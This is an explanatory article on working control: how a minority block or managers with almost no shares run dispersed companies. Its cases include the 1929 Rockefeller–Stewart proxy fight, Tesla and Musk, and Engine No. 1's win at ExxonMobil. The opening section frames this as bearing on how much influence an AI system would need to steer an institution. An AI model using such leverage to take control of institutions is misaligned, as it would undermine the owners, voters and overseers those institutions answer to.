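# Working control: how a united minority can run an institution whose owners or voters are scattered

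## What control of a company means when no one owns most of it

Working control is the ability to run a company without owning most of its shares. It arises because a large company can have many thousands of shareholders, each with a tiny fraction of the votes, and many of them never vote or let someone else vote for them. A person with a fifth of the shares, or a management team with almost none, can then decide who runs the company year after year. The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means made the idea famous in their 1932 book *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*. The idea also applies outside business, because many institutions depend on the choices of people who do not coordinate. It is relevant to how much influence an outsider, including an AI system, would need to steer one of them.

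### Votes, directors and proxies

A company raises money by selling shares, and ordinary shares usually carry votes. Delaware's rules are a good guide to American practice because so many large companies are incorporated there. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* and the sections that follow it, shareholders elect directors at an annual meeting, and each share carries one vote unless the company's charter provides otherwise. By default, the holders of a majority of the voting shares must attend or send a representative for the meeting to be valid, and the candidates with the most votes win, even if they fall short of half. But nearly 66 percent of the companies in the S&P 1500 share index require some form of majority vote when nobody opposes the company's own candidates, according to the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Annual Meetings of Stockholders*.

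Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the elected directors manage the company's business or direct the people who do, and they normally act by majority vote. In practice they choose the chief executive. Shareholders do not vote on what the company makes or whom it hires. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, some major transactions need the shareholders' consent as well as the board's, but on most matters whoever can rely on a majority of the directors controls the company.

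Winning an election is easier than removing a sitting board. An election depends only on the shares whose owners take part, but removing a director mid-term requires a majority of all shares entitled to vote, so owners who don't vote make removal harder. If directors serve staggered terms, with only some standing for election each year, the default rule lets shareholders remove them only for cause.

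Few small shareholders have reason to attend a meeting in person. Instead they can sign a proxy, which authorises someone else to vote their shares. The company's management usually sends out the forms and chooses who will cast the votes. Much of managers' power over scattered owners comes from these proxies.

### Ownership, control and management

Economists before Berle and Means generally spoke of two groups, owners and managers. Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, argued that they needed three concepts, which he proposed to call ownership, control and management. Ownership is having an interest in an enterprise, which means being able to expect someone to run it partly for your benefit. Control is power over the enterprise, and management is the action of running it.

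His example was a child who owns a business and has almost no power over it, because a guardian with little interest in it holds that power. If the guardian hires someone to run the business, then the interest, the power and the running of it each belong to a different person. This separation was historically unusual. Berle and Means noted in *The Divergence of Interest Between Ownership and Control*, a chapter of their book, that the owner-worker before the industrial revolution performed all three functions.

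In a loose sense, almost everyone connected with a company has some power over it, even if only a little, including the office boy, the tax authorities and the suppliers. Means reserved the word "control" for the major powers. His practical test was who has "the actual power to select the board of directors (or its majority)". They may have it because they command a majority of the votes, or because they can put pressure on the people who choose the directors. He allowed for exceptions, such as a bank that chooses no directors but dictates policy to a company deeply in debt to it.

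Courts have disagreed about when a shareholder without a majority controls a company. J. Travis Laster, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, describes two schools of thought in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What History Tells Us About Non-Majority Control* (2026). In the first, the test is whether the shareholder controls the board, and in the second, it is whether the shareholder controls what the company does, through any mixture of shares, office, contracts and personal influence. A controlling shareholder owes legal duties to the company's other shareholders, and in 2025 Delaware adopted a statute that defines the term more formally. Means's test is based on control of the board, as in the first school, but it counts any source of power over the board's selection, as in the second.

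### Five types of control

Means distinguished five types of control, while warning that they shade into one another.

The simplest form of control is almost complete ownership. In his day, Henry Ford and his family held all the shares of the Ford Motor Company, and so all the votes. Under majority control, one person or a small group owns more than half of the stock. They have nearly all the powers of a sole owner, although a change to the charter may need a larger vote, and a well-organised minority can challenge them at meetings and in court. A majority of the stock in the very largest companies costs so much that few people ever hold one. Through a legal device, a controller can avoid this expense and command all or most of the votes while putting up only a small part of the money.

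Under minority control, a person or group dominates a company by owning a large block of its stock, but less than half. They need enough proxies from scattered owners to turn the block into a majority at the annual election, and no rival block around which the remaining votes could gather. Management control is the extreme case, in which no shareholder has even a large minority. In 1929, for instance, the biggest owner of the Pennsylvania Railroad held about a third of one percent of its stock. The managers select the people who receive the proxies, so they can in effect choose their own successors.

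Near-complete ownership, majority control and control through a legal device all rest on a legal right, or a supposed one, to cast most of the votes. Minority control and management control exist only in fact. The other shareholders could legally combine to outvote a holder of 15 percent, for example, but they rarely do. Means considered factual control more precarious than legal control, but he thought the difference shrank as a company grew and its shares spread out, until only "a virtual revolution" could dislodge the people in charge.

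He reported the phrase "working control" as a common name for minority control, but it suits management control just as well. In both cases, a person or group with less than half of the votes holds control in practice because of dispersion, the spreading of shares over many holders with no large one among them. A legal device needs no dispersion, because it lets someone hold most of the votes without putting up most of the money.

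Real companies mix the types. Means described a Baltimore utility whose managers felt threatened by a growing minority shareholder. They set up a voting trust, which is a form of control by legal device, and broke up the minority. After a year they dissolved the trust and returned to ordinary management control. In other companies, a large shareholder and the management, or two shareholders, shared power, and neither could ignore the other. Means called this joint control and suspected it was more typical of big companies than his own figures suggested.

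### Pyramids and other legal devices

The most important legal device among the largest companies was the pyramid. Suppose an operating company has $100 million of capital, all in voting shares. Buying a majority directly takes about $51 million. But the buyer can set up a holding company, which exists to own shares in other companies, and have it buy that stake. The buyer then keeps 51 percent of the holding company and sells the rest to the public, which reduces the cost of control to about $26 million. A second holding company on top of the first reduces it to about $13 million, and a third to under $7 million. With *n* layers of 51 percent holdings, control requires 0.51ⁿ of the operating company's capital, so each extra layer roughly halves the cost.

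Means wrote that two or three intermediate companies could bring the stake below one percent. Halving the stake at each layer still leaves it near 7 percent with three intermediate companies. The rest of the reduction comes from bonds and non-voting preferred stock, which raise money without adding votes. If each company in the example, including the operating company, raised half of its capital this way, every layer would cut the stake to about a quarter of what it was, and three intermediate companies would bring it down to 0.4 percent.

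The best-known American example is the railroad system of Oris and Mantis Van Sweringen, brothers who developed real estate in Cleveland. They bought their first railroad, the Nickel Plate, for $8.5 million in 1916, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Alleghany Corp*, because they needed its right-of-way for a line to their new suburb. By the beginning of 1930 they controlled eight major railroads, with combined assets of more than $2 billion, through an investment of less than $20 million. The table follows one chain of companies down from the top. It compares the brothers' share of the capital, as Means calculated it, with the share they would have had if every holding in the chain had been 51 percent and every company had issued only voting stock.

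| Company | Stake if every link were 51 percent | Van Sweringens' actual stake |
|---|---|---|
| General Securities Corporation | 51% | 51% |
| Alleghany Corporation | 26% | 8% |
| Chesapeake Corporation | 13% | 4% |
| Chesapeake and Ohio Railway | 7% | under 1% |
| Hocking Valley Railway | 3.5% | 0.25% |

The brothers' stake fell much faster than simple halving would predict. Part of the reason is borrowed money. Their investment was less than one percent of the total capital but about two percent of the capital represented by stock, which implies that roughly half of the capital carried no shares. The other reason, given in one of Means's footnotes, is that at some points in the chain, notably at Alleghany, the brothers held a large minority of the stock instead of a majority. The standard example of control through a legal device was therefore partly a case of working control. Working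 control is common in pyramids. *The Corporate Pyramid Fable* (Bank and Cheffins, 2010) points out that a company can dictate director elections in the tier below with less than 50 percent of the stock, because many small shareholders will not vote.

Means described three other devices, one of which was non-voting stock. When Dodge Brothers, the car maker, issued shares in 1925, neither its preferred stock nor four-fifths of its common stock carried a vote for directors. The investment bank Dillon Read needed only 250,001 voting shares, worth less than $2.25 million, to control a $130 million company.

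Means also listed stock with extra votes as a legal device for control. Cities Service, a utility company, sold a million preferred shares at a par value of $1 each to the firm H. L. Doherty. Each carried a full vote, while each common share carried a twentieth of one. For $1 million, Doherty could thus cast 27 percent of the votes in a company with about $1 billion in assets. This minority gave Doherty what Means called virtual control only because hundreds of thousands of small holders had the rest of the votes.

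The last was the voting trust, in which shareholders hand their stock to trustees. The trustees cast all the votes, and the shareholders receive certificates that entitle them to the dividends. This separates control from ownership completely. In Means's time New York limited such trusts to ten years. The Delaware Code now lets the parties choose any period.

Pyramids are now rare in the United States, though common elsewhere. Bank and Cheffins cite a 45-country comparison in which pyramids controlled only 0.91 percent of American public companies. American founders and families who want more votes than their money would buy mostly use shares with unequal votes instead. Scholars disagree about how common pyramids were in the 1930s. *The great pyramids of America*, a study in the Strategic Management Journal, describes them as ubiquitous. Bank and Cheffins argue that they were widespread only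 among utilities, where a 1935 law broke them up. In their main data, 331 of the 1,736 companies registered with the federal securities regulator at the end of 1935 had another company holding at least 10 percent of them. That is a rough upper limit on how many registered companies sat beneath another in a pyramid, but the limit is fairly high, and several large business empires had already collapsed by then.

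### The 200 largest companies in 1929

To find out how often each type occurred, Means listed the 200 largest American non-financial companies at the end of 1929. The list had 42 railroads, 52 public utilities and 106 industrial companies, which together held nearly half the assets of all non-financial corporations. Bratton (2020), in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property Revisited*, credits Means with the statistical work in the book, which gives the same main figures.

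| Type of ultimate control | Share of companies | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Near-complete ownership | 6% | 4% |
| Majority control | 5% | 2% |
| Control through a legal device | 21% | 22% |
| Minority control | 23% | 14% |
| Management control | 44% | 58% |
| None (in receivership) | 1% | negligible |

Management control accounted for a larger share of the wealth than of the companies, so it was most common among the biggest firms, while minority control was more common among the smaller ones. Owners with half or more of the stock controlled only 11 percent of the companies. Ownership and control had separated furthest in railroads and utilities. Managers or people using a legal device controlled 54 percent of the industrial companies.

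The word "ultimate" in the table's first column affects the totals. When one corporation controlled another through a large minority block, Means looked at who controlled the first corporation. If its managers did, he counted both companies as management controlled. His railroad figures include several lines of this kind. *Berle and Means revisited* (Mizruchi 2004) describes the 88 management-controlled firms as ones in which no owner held as much as 20 percent, but under Means's rules the 88 included some firms whose dominant shareholder was another company run by its own managers.

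The quality of the information also varied widely. Means had reasonably definite facts for nearly two-thirds of the companies. For others he pieced together newspaper reports, and for some he relied on what he called general "street knowledge". The railroad data are the most reliable, because a congressional inquiry had traced the railroads' shares through brokers to the real owners. When Means checked an earlier version of his railroad classifications against the inquiry's findings, he found almost no errors. He considered the data on industrial companies the least accurate, and he warned that in many cases the percentages rested "only on careful guesses". Later researchers have argued at length about how common dispersed ownership was then and is now.

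Others accepted the categories and asked whether they mattered. Bratton recounts that the economists George Stigler and Claire Friedland reused them for a conference on the book's fiftieth anniversary. They found no link between the type of control and executives' pay in three sets of data from the period, and a significant link with profits in only one of five tests. These results concern what managers did with control, not whether they had it. Stigler and Friedland also objected that the categories ignored how easily a rival could contest control, which is more awkward for Means. If an outsider could easily unseat a company's managers, those managers had little actual power to select the board.

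Means put the line between minority control and management control at roughly 20 percent of the voting stock. Except where he traced control through another corporation, no company he classed as management controlled had a dominant holder known to own more than 5 percent. When the dominant holding was between 5 and 20 percent, he usually recorded joint control by a minority and the management. He made an exception for the United States Rubber Company, which he classed as minority controlled although the Du Pont family reportedly held only 14 percent, partly because a Du Pont executive had taken over as its president. He also leaned toward minority control for Allied Chemical, where a Belgian group had 18.1 percent.

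The 20 percent line was a rule of thumb, heavily influenced by John D. Rockefeller Jr.'s 1929 fight with the management of Standard Oil of Indiana. As Laster recounts on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Berle and Means concluded that Rockefeller's stake of about 15 percent was probably the smallest that would let a shareholder keep control against management's wishes, and they chose 20 percent as a safer presumption for other cases.

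## Control by a minority shareholder: Standard Oil of Indiana and Tesla

A shareholder with 15 percent of a company's votes needs roughly another 35 percent from others to win an election in which everyone votes. Yet some shareholders with a block this size win every year. Means described such a block as a nucleus around which the proxies of scattered owners gather.

A large shareholder hardly needs to campaign as long as the management is friendly, because the company's ordinary mailing brings in the votes. Railroad men and bankers knew this well before Means wrote about it. E. H. Harriman, who ran the Union Pacific Railroad, admitted to investigators that owning 20 percent of a railroad's stock, or having the cooperation of those who did, was enough for absolute control, as Laster (2025) recounts in *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control*. Dillon Read, the bank that controlled Dodge Brothers,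 thought 15 or 20 percent "in friendly hands" would normally be enough if the other shares were well scattered. A 1927 textbook repeated both estimates and added that a contested election would take more, though usually still much less than half.

Means thought minority control was hard to keep in a small company, where a rival might buy a majority. No outsider could afford to buy a majority of a very large one, such as General Motors. A challenger would have to write to tens or hundreds of thousands of shareholders to seek their votes, and perhaps pay for a publicity campaign. The people already in control can charge the cost of their defence to the company.

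But this last advantage belongs to whoever runs the company day to day, and a large shareholder often leaves that to hired managers. If the managers turn against the shareholder, they have the proxy forms and the company's money. Means considered this the serious limitation on minority control, and his main example was the fight at Standard Oil of Indiana.

### The fight between Rockefeller and Stewart

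Standard Oil of Indiana came out of the 1911 break-up of the Standard Oil trust, which John D. Rockefeller Jr.'s father had founded. In 1931, Means put the younger Rockefeller's holding at 14.5 percent of the voting stock, counting the shares of family members and charitable institutions. The 1932 book puts it at 14.9 percent, according to Laster. Means wrote that Rockefeller had been in substantial control for years, but the chairman of the board, Colonel Robert Stewart, was the driving force in the business.

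The two men fell out over the oil scandals of President Harding's time. The Continental Trading Company had turned its profits into government bonds after a 1921 deal that Stewart helped guarantee. In February 1928 Stewart told a Senate committee that he had not personally received any of the bonds. On April 24 he told the same committee that $759,500 worth had passed through his hands and that he had put them in trust, as Time's *Rockefeller v. Stewart* reported.

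Three days later Rockefeller wrote to Stewart and asked him to resign, as Stewart had promised to do on request. On April 30 he wrote again about a plan to put the matter to a special shareholders' meeting, and said he expected Stewart to send out the notice at once. Stewart neither resigned nor sent the notice. Rockefeller then published the letters and announced that he had lost confidence in Stewart's leadership. According to Time, Stewart's office replied that it contemplated no meeting of stockholders or directors. Rockefeller had no legal claim to most of the votes, so he could only ask, and he had to wait for the next annual election on March 7, 1929, more than ten months after his first letter.

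Stewart refused to let Rockefeller use the company's proxy machinery for that election. In an ordinary year, shareholders who signed the company's form would have given their votes to people acceptable to both men. Now those forms would help Stewart, who also had the full support of the existing board. Rockefeller had to send out his own forms, at considerable expense. Time counted 58,000 shareholders and expected only a handful of them at the meeting. Nearly all the others would vote through one of the two rival sets of proxies.

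Rockefeller hired Charles Evans Hughes, a former secretary of state, to handle any legal trouble at the meeting, according to Time's *Rockefeller vs Stewart*. Rockefeller was travelling in Egypt. His New York office promised that he would leave the company's policies alone if he won, according to a 1929 instalment of Time's *Rockefeller v. Stewart*, so the shareholders were judging Stewart rather than a new business plan.

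Stewart appealed to the 16,000 employees who owned stock. During the fight, his board also declared a 50 percent stock dividend and a cash dividend of $1.12½, which Time took as a reminder that Stewart's side could pay shareholders. A stock dividend gives all holders extra shares in proportion to their holdings, so no one's fraction of the company changes, but Means thought it might still have a large psychological effect.

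The outcome still seemed uncertain four days before the meeting, when one side reportedly claimed a majority of the votes and the other a majority of the shareholders. Rockefeller's candidates won by 5,519,210 votes to 2,954,986, and Stewart left the company.

### Rockefeller's own votes

The company had 9,284,688 shares outstanding, and the holders of about 91 percent of them voted. Rockefeller's side won 65 percent of the votes cast, or 59 percent of all possible votes, so he would have won even if every absent shareholder had voted for Stewart.

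Rockefeller kept control in 1929 even though most of the scattered owners paid attention and chose a side. Low turnout therefore cannot explain the result, as it would in the simplest picture of working control, where a minority rules because the other owners don't vote. Owners' inattention may well explain how he kept control in quiet years. Dispersion still helped him in 1929, because Stewart had no second large block to recruit.

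A 14.5 percent stake came to about 1.35 million votes. The table shows what the result would have been if those votes had been missing, or if they had belonged to a friend of Stewart's. It assumes that the whole block voted for Rockefeller's side and that nobody else would have changed their vote.

| What the 14.5 percent block does | Votes against Stewart | Votes for Stewart | Share against Stewart |
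|---|---|---|---|
| Votes against Stewart, as in 1929 | 5,519,210 | 2,954,986 | 65.1% |
| Does not vote | 4,172,930 | 2,954,986 | 58.5% |
| Votes for Stewart | 4,172,930 | 4,301,266 | 49.2% |

Rockefeller would still have won easily without his own votes, but if the same block had voted for Stewart, Stewart would have survived by about 128,000 votes. Whether the block "decided" the election therefore depends on whether the actual result is compared with the block not voting or with it voting for Stewart. Using the book's figure of 14.9 percent changes the results by less than half a percentage point.

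The block's 1.35 million votes also meant that Rockefeller needed only about 41 percent of the other votes cast, while Stewart needed about 59 percent. Rockefeller got 58.5 percent of them, so he would have won even if he had owned no shares, provided that the same people would still have supported him.

### Why the other shareholders followed him

According to Laster, Berle and Means attributed Rockefeller's victory to the initial block of votes, his standing in the community and the merits of his proposals. Each could have brought in votes, and the count does not show how much each contributed.

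Rockefeller had a strong case against Stewart. Stewart had changed his story to the Senate within about two months, and the week Rockefeller's letters came out, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce passed a resolution calling on shareholders to repudiate people who misrepresent them. The Press Association's wire report on the result, *Oil Company Director*, described the vote as the investors' judgement on "moral fitness". An unknown critic with the same case might have won many of the same votes, if they could have reached the shareholders.

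Reaching the other shareholders took money. A large block matters beyond its votes partly because it gives its holder a reason to spend that money. For every dollar a better chairman added to the company's value, the Rockefeller block gained 14.5 cents. A shareholder with an average holding of about 140 shares gained less than two-thousandths of a cent, too little to justify paying for 58,000 letters and a famous lawyer. Rockefeller was also rich enough to pay for a campaign whether or not it made financial sense.

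Rockefeller's prestige probably helped as well. A 1956 law review article, which Laster quotes, reported a general view that his standing in the financial world was "more than an incidental factor", and concluded that only the most formidable challengers could unseat a management. A Supreme Court justice described a similar influence at the Great Northern Railway in a 1904 dissent. James J. Hill and his associates owned about a third of the railway, more than twice Rockefeller's stake in Standard Oil of Indiana, and some 1,800 shareholders held the rest. Yet the justice wrote that Hill dominated the company through proxies because of the confidence people had in him.

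Rockefeller's block could also have attracted votes from other shareholders. A small owner who disliked Stewart had little reason to support a challenger who had no chance of winning, but Rockefeller had a chance because he started with 14.5 percent. Subtracting his shares from the count removes the votes he cast himself but not any votes his stake attracted, so the 58.5 percent does not show that the stake was unimportant.

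Means asked whether men with less prestige and money could have kept control with 15 percent, and whether Rockefeller could have kept it with appreciably less. He left both questions open, yet the case became the main support for the 20 percent line. That seems like a lot to rest on one election in which Rockefeller was among the most famous men in the country, his opponent was in disgrace, and the margin was wide enough that Rockefeller could have won without voting his shares.

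The fight is better evidence about how much power comes with running a company. Stewart was chairman, with a united board, the company's proxy machinery and access to thousands of shareholders who worked for the company. He got about 41 percent of the votes outside the Rockefeller block. These advantages were not enough to keep him in control against this opponent and after this scandal.

### Musk's position at Tesla

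In 1929 the chairman and the large shareholder of Standard Oil of Indiana were on opposite sides. At the car maker Tesla, Elon Musk was both chairman and a large shareholder, so it is much harder to say where his power came from.

The question of whether Musk controlled Tesla reached Delaware's courts because judges there look more closely at a company's dealings with a shareholder who controls it. In 2018, in a case about Tesla's purchase of the solar company SolarCity, one judge inferred that he did. That ruling let the claim go forward but did not settle the question. After a trial about Musk's pay, Kathaleen McCormick, who heads the Court of Chancery, found in *Tornetta v. Musk* (2024) that "at least as to this transaction, Musk controlled Tesla."

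The transaction was a 2018 pay plan that offered Musk options in 12 instalments, each for 1 percent of the shares then outstanding. He would earn an instalment each time Tesla's market value grew by another $50 billion, provided the company also met targets for revenue or earnings. The plan was worth up to $55.8 billion. Musk owned 21.9 percent of Tesla at the time, just above the threshold Berle and Means had set.

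Those shares did not decide the shareholder vote on the plan. Tesla had made the plan conditional on approval by a majority of the other shareholders, and 73 percent of the votes cast were in favour without counting Musk's or his brother's, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Court Applies Traditional Entire Fairness Standard to Large Equity Award* (2024). The result resembles that of the 1929 vote without Rockefeller's block, but it is less informative. Standard Oil of Indiana's shareholders had heard both sides of a public quarrel for most of a year, while Tesla's relied on a proxy statement that, as McCormick found, wrongly described key directors as independent and omitted details of how the plan had come about.

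McCormick looked for control at an earlier stage, when the board was working out what to offer Musk. Here his votes mattered less than his personal position. He was chief executive, chairman and, by reputation, founder, although he had not been in charge when Tesla began. According to the Jim Hamilton Blog (2024), McCormick called him a "Superstar CEO" and wrote that his status created a "distortion field" and that Tesla depended heavily on him. The people negotiating with him for Tesla were his friends and associates. The chair of the compensation committee had known him for 15 years. Another member had done business with him for more than 20 years and regularly went on holiday with his family. The company's top lawyer, who carried messages between Musk and the committee, had been his divorce lawyer.

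Musk proposed the size and structure of the grant, and the board worked from his proposal until he lowered the request himself six months later. He changed the timetable or the terms just before six of the ten meetings where directors discussed the plan. The committee's chair testified that he and Musk "were not on different sides of things."

Tesla's dependence on Musk is a weaker source of power than it looks. Such dependence gives a chief executive leverage mainly if he might leave, and McCormick found that Musk had no intention of leaving and had said so from the start. The directors apparently never asked whether they needed the plan to keep him. Admiration or friendship explains that omission better than fear of losing him does.

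### Control or only influence

Critics of the decision accept that Musk had a great deal of influence but do not think it amounted to control. *The Lost History of Transaction-Specific Control* (Pollman and Will 2025) argues that Delaware historically looked for a majority of the votes, or close to a majority together with actual control of the business, and that recent decisions paid too little attention to stock and too much to other signs of influence. Some judges had gone further and required that a minority holder be able to punish directors and shareholders who disobey, as a majority owner can. On this view, directors who like a chief executive and give him what he asks for have made a choice, perhaps a bad one. Tesla's directors could have refused, and Musk could not have voted them out with his 22 percent unless many other shareholders had joined him.

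The critics have a point if the test is Means's, the actual power to select the board. The trial was about one pay negotiation, and McCormick could decide it without finding that Musk could choose Tesla's board. But directors with such close ties to a man may do what he wants without being threatened, so the absence of punishment is only weak evidence that he lacked power over them. Laster replies mainly with history, arguing that courts have taken office, relationships and small blocks of stock into account for more than a century.

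The ideal comparisons for Musk would be a passive investor who owned the same 21.9 percent and a Musk who had sold all his shares. Neither existed, but older rulings that Laster discusses in his article and on the CLS Blue Sky Blog provide rough substitutes.

| Company and ruling | Holder's stake | Holder's position | Did the court find control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loft, 1938 | about 11% | President and chairman | Yes |
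| Tesla, 2024 | 21.9% | Chief executive, chairman and founder | Yes, over the pay plan |
| Morton's, 2013 | 27.7% | Investment firm with two of ten directors | No, on the facts alleged |
| Southern Pacific, 1912 | 37.5%, later 46% | Railroad whose head became Southern Pacific's president | Yes |
| Marriott, 1971 | 46% | Family holding, with independent directors on the board | No |

The size of the stake alone does not explain the outcomes of these cases, since an 11 percent holder who ran the company had control and a 27.7 percent holder with two board seats did not. In the three companies where courts found control, the holder or the holder's own chief also held the top office. At Marriott, even a 46 percent stake was not enough for a court to conclude that the family dominated the other directors. The comparison is rough because the courts applied different laws in different decades and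 the Morton's case never reached trial, but it suggests that judges have treated a stake of this size as one factor in control, and often not the main one.

On December 19, 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed McCormick's cancellation of the pay plan, partly because a court could no longer put everyone back where they had started, according to a memo by the law firm Simpson Thacher, *Delaware Supreme Court* (2025). The justices restored the plan in full and awarded $1 in damages to the shareholder who had sued, as Bell, Kristy and Grasso report in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Rescission*. They had "varying views" on whether Musk and the directors had done wrong, and did not address whether Musk had controlled the transaction, according to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's Tesla Compensation* (2025). Laster's blog post lists the ruling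 as upholding McCormick on liability, which does not fit the Paul, Weiss account. Her findings of fact about the negotiation are still useful evidence, but the state's highest court has neither endorsed nor rejected her conclusion from them.

Musk has acted as though the votes matter. In January 2024 he wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25 percent of the votes, which he described as enough to be influential but not so much that other shareholders could not overturn him. The restored plan moves him toward that level. Tesla's side had estimated that it could raise his stake from 21.9 percent to at most 28.3 percent. He may be underrating what 25 percent can do. *Shareholder Voting Power*, by Jonathon Zytnick on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports measurements which indicate that holders of that size are often extremely hard to outvote. Still,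 a few more points of stock would have added little to his hold over the directors who negotiated his pay in 2018. The extra votes would matter more if those directors left or his reputation faded, because he would still have them.

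## Control by managers who own almost no shares

In 1929 the managers of the Pennsylvania Railroad owned almost none of its shares, unlike Musk, who had a fifth of Tesla's shares as well as its top jobs. Yet nobody else was in a position to choose the railroad's board. This is called management control, and Means classified more of the largest American companies under it than under any other kind of control.

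### How managers choose their own successors

At election time, small shareholders can abstain, attend the meeting to no effect, or sign the company's proxy form, which gives their votes to a proxy committee that management has picked. The committee elects directors who keep the managers in office, and the managers pick the committee again the next year.

The closest parallel Means found was the Catholic Church, where the pope selects the cardinals, who select the next pope. The managers need enough signed proxy forms to make the meeting valid, but in an ordinary year no one else sends shareholders a rival form.

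The forms still work in much the same way. Under ExxonMobil's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting and Proxy Statement* (2026), if shareholders sign the form without marking any choices, the company votes their shares for all the board's candidates and follows the board's recommendations on everything else. Shareholders can withhold their votes from a candidate, but in an uncontested election they have nobody else to vote for.

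### The Pennsylvania Railroad in 1929

The Pennsylvania Railroad, Means's clearest example, had about 11.5 million shares. The largest holder, a provident and loan association for the railroad's employees, had 0.34 percent of them, and the second largest, William Potts of Wyebrooke, Pennsylvania, had 0.2 percent. The 20 largest holders together had 2.7 percent, less than a fifth of Rockefeller's stake in Standard Oil of Indiana. They were individuals, family estates, insurers and brokerage houses, with no obvious reason to act together. Only 236 shareholders owned more than 500 shares, and together they held less than 5 percent.

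The 19 directors also owned very little. None had as much as a tenth of 1 percent of the shares, and Means calculated that together they could not have owned more than 0.7 percent.

The largest utility, American Telephone and Telegraph, and the largest industrial company, United States Steel, looked similar. Neither had a shareholder with as much as 1 percent, and the top 20 holders had 4.6 percent of American Telephone and Telegraph and 6.4 percent of United States Steel. These figures are rougher because they count a broker's account as one owner even if it holds many clients' shares. When congressional investigators corrected for this at the Pennsylvania, the top 20 holders' share fell from 3.6 to 2.7 percent.

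Companies with ownership this dispersed were probably less typical in 1929 than Berle and Means's totals suggest. Cheffins's *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle–Means Corporation* reports that they had direct evidence for only 21 of the 88 companies they classed as management controlled. They presumed that managers controlled some of the others and traced control of the rest through another corporation. In 1940 a government committee with legal powers to collect data found that only 61 of the 200 largest companies had no centre of ownership control. The committee did not use Means's 20 percent line, so the two counts are not strictly comparable. Berle himself wrote in 1959 that shareholders had usually held working control in 1929 and that management control had since become the norm.

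### Why small shareholders stay passive

Suppose that better managers would have added $10 million to the value of the Pennsylvania, and that a campaign to install them would have cost $500,000 and had an even chance of success. The campaign would be well worthwhile for the shareholders as a group, who would spend $500,000 for an expected gain of $5 million. But whoever organises it pays the whole cost and receives only a fraction of the gain. Someone with 500 shares, enough to rank among the few hundred largest holders, owned about 0.004 percent of the railroad and could expect to gain about $220. Even if the 20 largest holders had agreed to split the cost, their combined expected gain would have been only $135,000, less than the $500,000 they would have spent.

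In general, a campaign pays for its organiser only if

*s* × *p* × *G* > *C*

where *s* is the organiser's fraction of the shares, *p* is the chance that the campaign succeeds, *G* is the gain to all shareholders and *C* is the cost. In the example, *s* would have to be above 10 percent. The other shareholders get their part of the gain whether they helped or not, so each of them does best to wait for someone else to act.

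The same reasoning applies to the smaller task of deciding how to vote. It takes an hour or two of reading, but one small holding has almost no chance of changing the result. ExxonMobil's *One share, One vote*, a web page for individual investors, says that an investor may have to vote on dozens of proposals from every company they own shares in, which can be too much for people with jobs and families. Shareholders can therefore be passive without being ignorant, lazy or happy with the management.

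Managers have the opposite incentive, because the company pays for their side of a contest. ExxonMobil's directors and executive officers together own about 0.03 percent of its shares. If the company spends $1 million to defend the directors' seats, they bear about $300 of that as shareholders. The other shareholders, including those who want the directors out, pay the rest.

Investment funds have since bought many of the shares that small owners used to hold, but Cheffins argues that shareholders are still passive by default. Index funds, which buy shares to match a market index, try to keep their costs low, so they have little reason to spend money on improving any one company. But a fund with 7 or 8 percent of a company's votes can easily affect an election, and voting for a challenger costs much less than mounting a challenge.

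### Revolts at Childs and Youngstown

Managers who own almost no shares sometimes lose control, and Means gave two examples of revolts against them. In 1929 a minority group of shareholders expelled the managers of the Childs restaurant chain, who had made themselves unpopular, allegedly by trying to turn their customers into vegetarians. At about the same time, the managers of the steel company Youngstown Sheet & Tube faced a new minority group under Cyrus Eaton. They apparently preferred merging with the much larger Bethlehem Steel to letting Eaton take over, but the merger did not go through.

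Means compared shareholders in these fights to a populace that supports a palace revolution. The shareholders may help decide who takes over, but the new managers then control the proxy committee, and only another revolt can remove them.

### Engine No. 1's campaign at ExxonMobil

Engine No. 1, a little-known investment firm that opened in December 2020 with about $250 million, challenged the board of ExxonMobil, one of the world's largest companies. It owned only 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil's shares, according to both Ball, Miller and Westcott (2021), in *Was the Exxon Fight a Bellwether?*, and Skadden's *What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean* (2021). It argued that ExxonMobil had performed poorly, was adapting too slowly to changes in the energy industry and had too few directors with energy experience. During the campaign, ExxonMobil consulted another investor, D. E. Shaw, and appointed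 three new directors to head off the fight, but Engine No. 1 continued its challenge.

Sixteen candidates stood for 12 seats on ExxonMobil's board in May 2021. Eight of the company's candidates, including the chief executive, Darren Woods, won easily with around 2.7 or 2.8 billion votes each. The table shows the certified results for the other eight, from ExxonMobil's *Form 8-K/A* (2021).

| Candidate | Nominated by | Votes in favour (millions) | Won a seat? |
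|---|---|---|---|
| Kaisa Hietala | Engine No. 1 | 1,511 | Yes |
| Gregory Goff | Engine No. 1 | 1,426 | Yes |
| Alexander Karsner | Engine No. 1 | 1,218 | Yes |
| Steven Kandarian | ExxonMobil | 1,173 | Yes |
| Douglas Oberhelman | ExxonMobil | 1,145 | No |
| Wan Zulkiflee | ExxonMobil | 1,100 | No |
| Samuel Palmisano | ExxonMobil | 1,098 | No |
| Anders Runevad | Engine No. 1 | 295 | No |

Engine No. 1 therefore won three seats. Wan Zulkiflee, one of the directors whom ExxonMobil had appointed to avoid the contest, lost his.

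Engine No. 1's own shares had almost no effect on the result. Its 0.02 percent stake carried about 850,000 votes, while Karsner finished 72.7 million votes ahead of Oberhelman, the closest loser. The votes came from large investors, as Ball and colleagues describe. Among fund managers, BlackRock, with 6.7 percent of the shares, voted for all three winners; Vanguard, with 8.3 percent, voted for Hietala and Goff; and State Street voted for Hietala and Karsner. The Californian pension fund CalPERS and the British investor Legal & General backed all four of Engine No. 1's candidates. Two proxy advisers, firms that advise investors how to vote, also supported some of the four.

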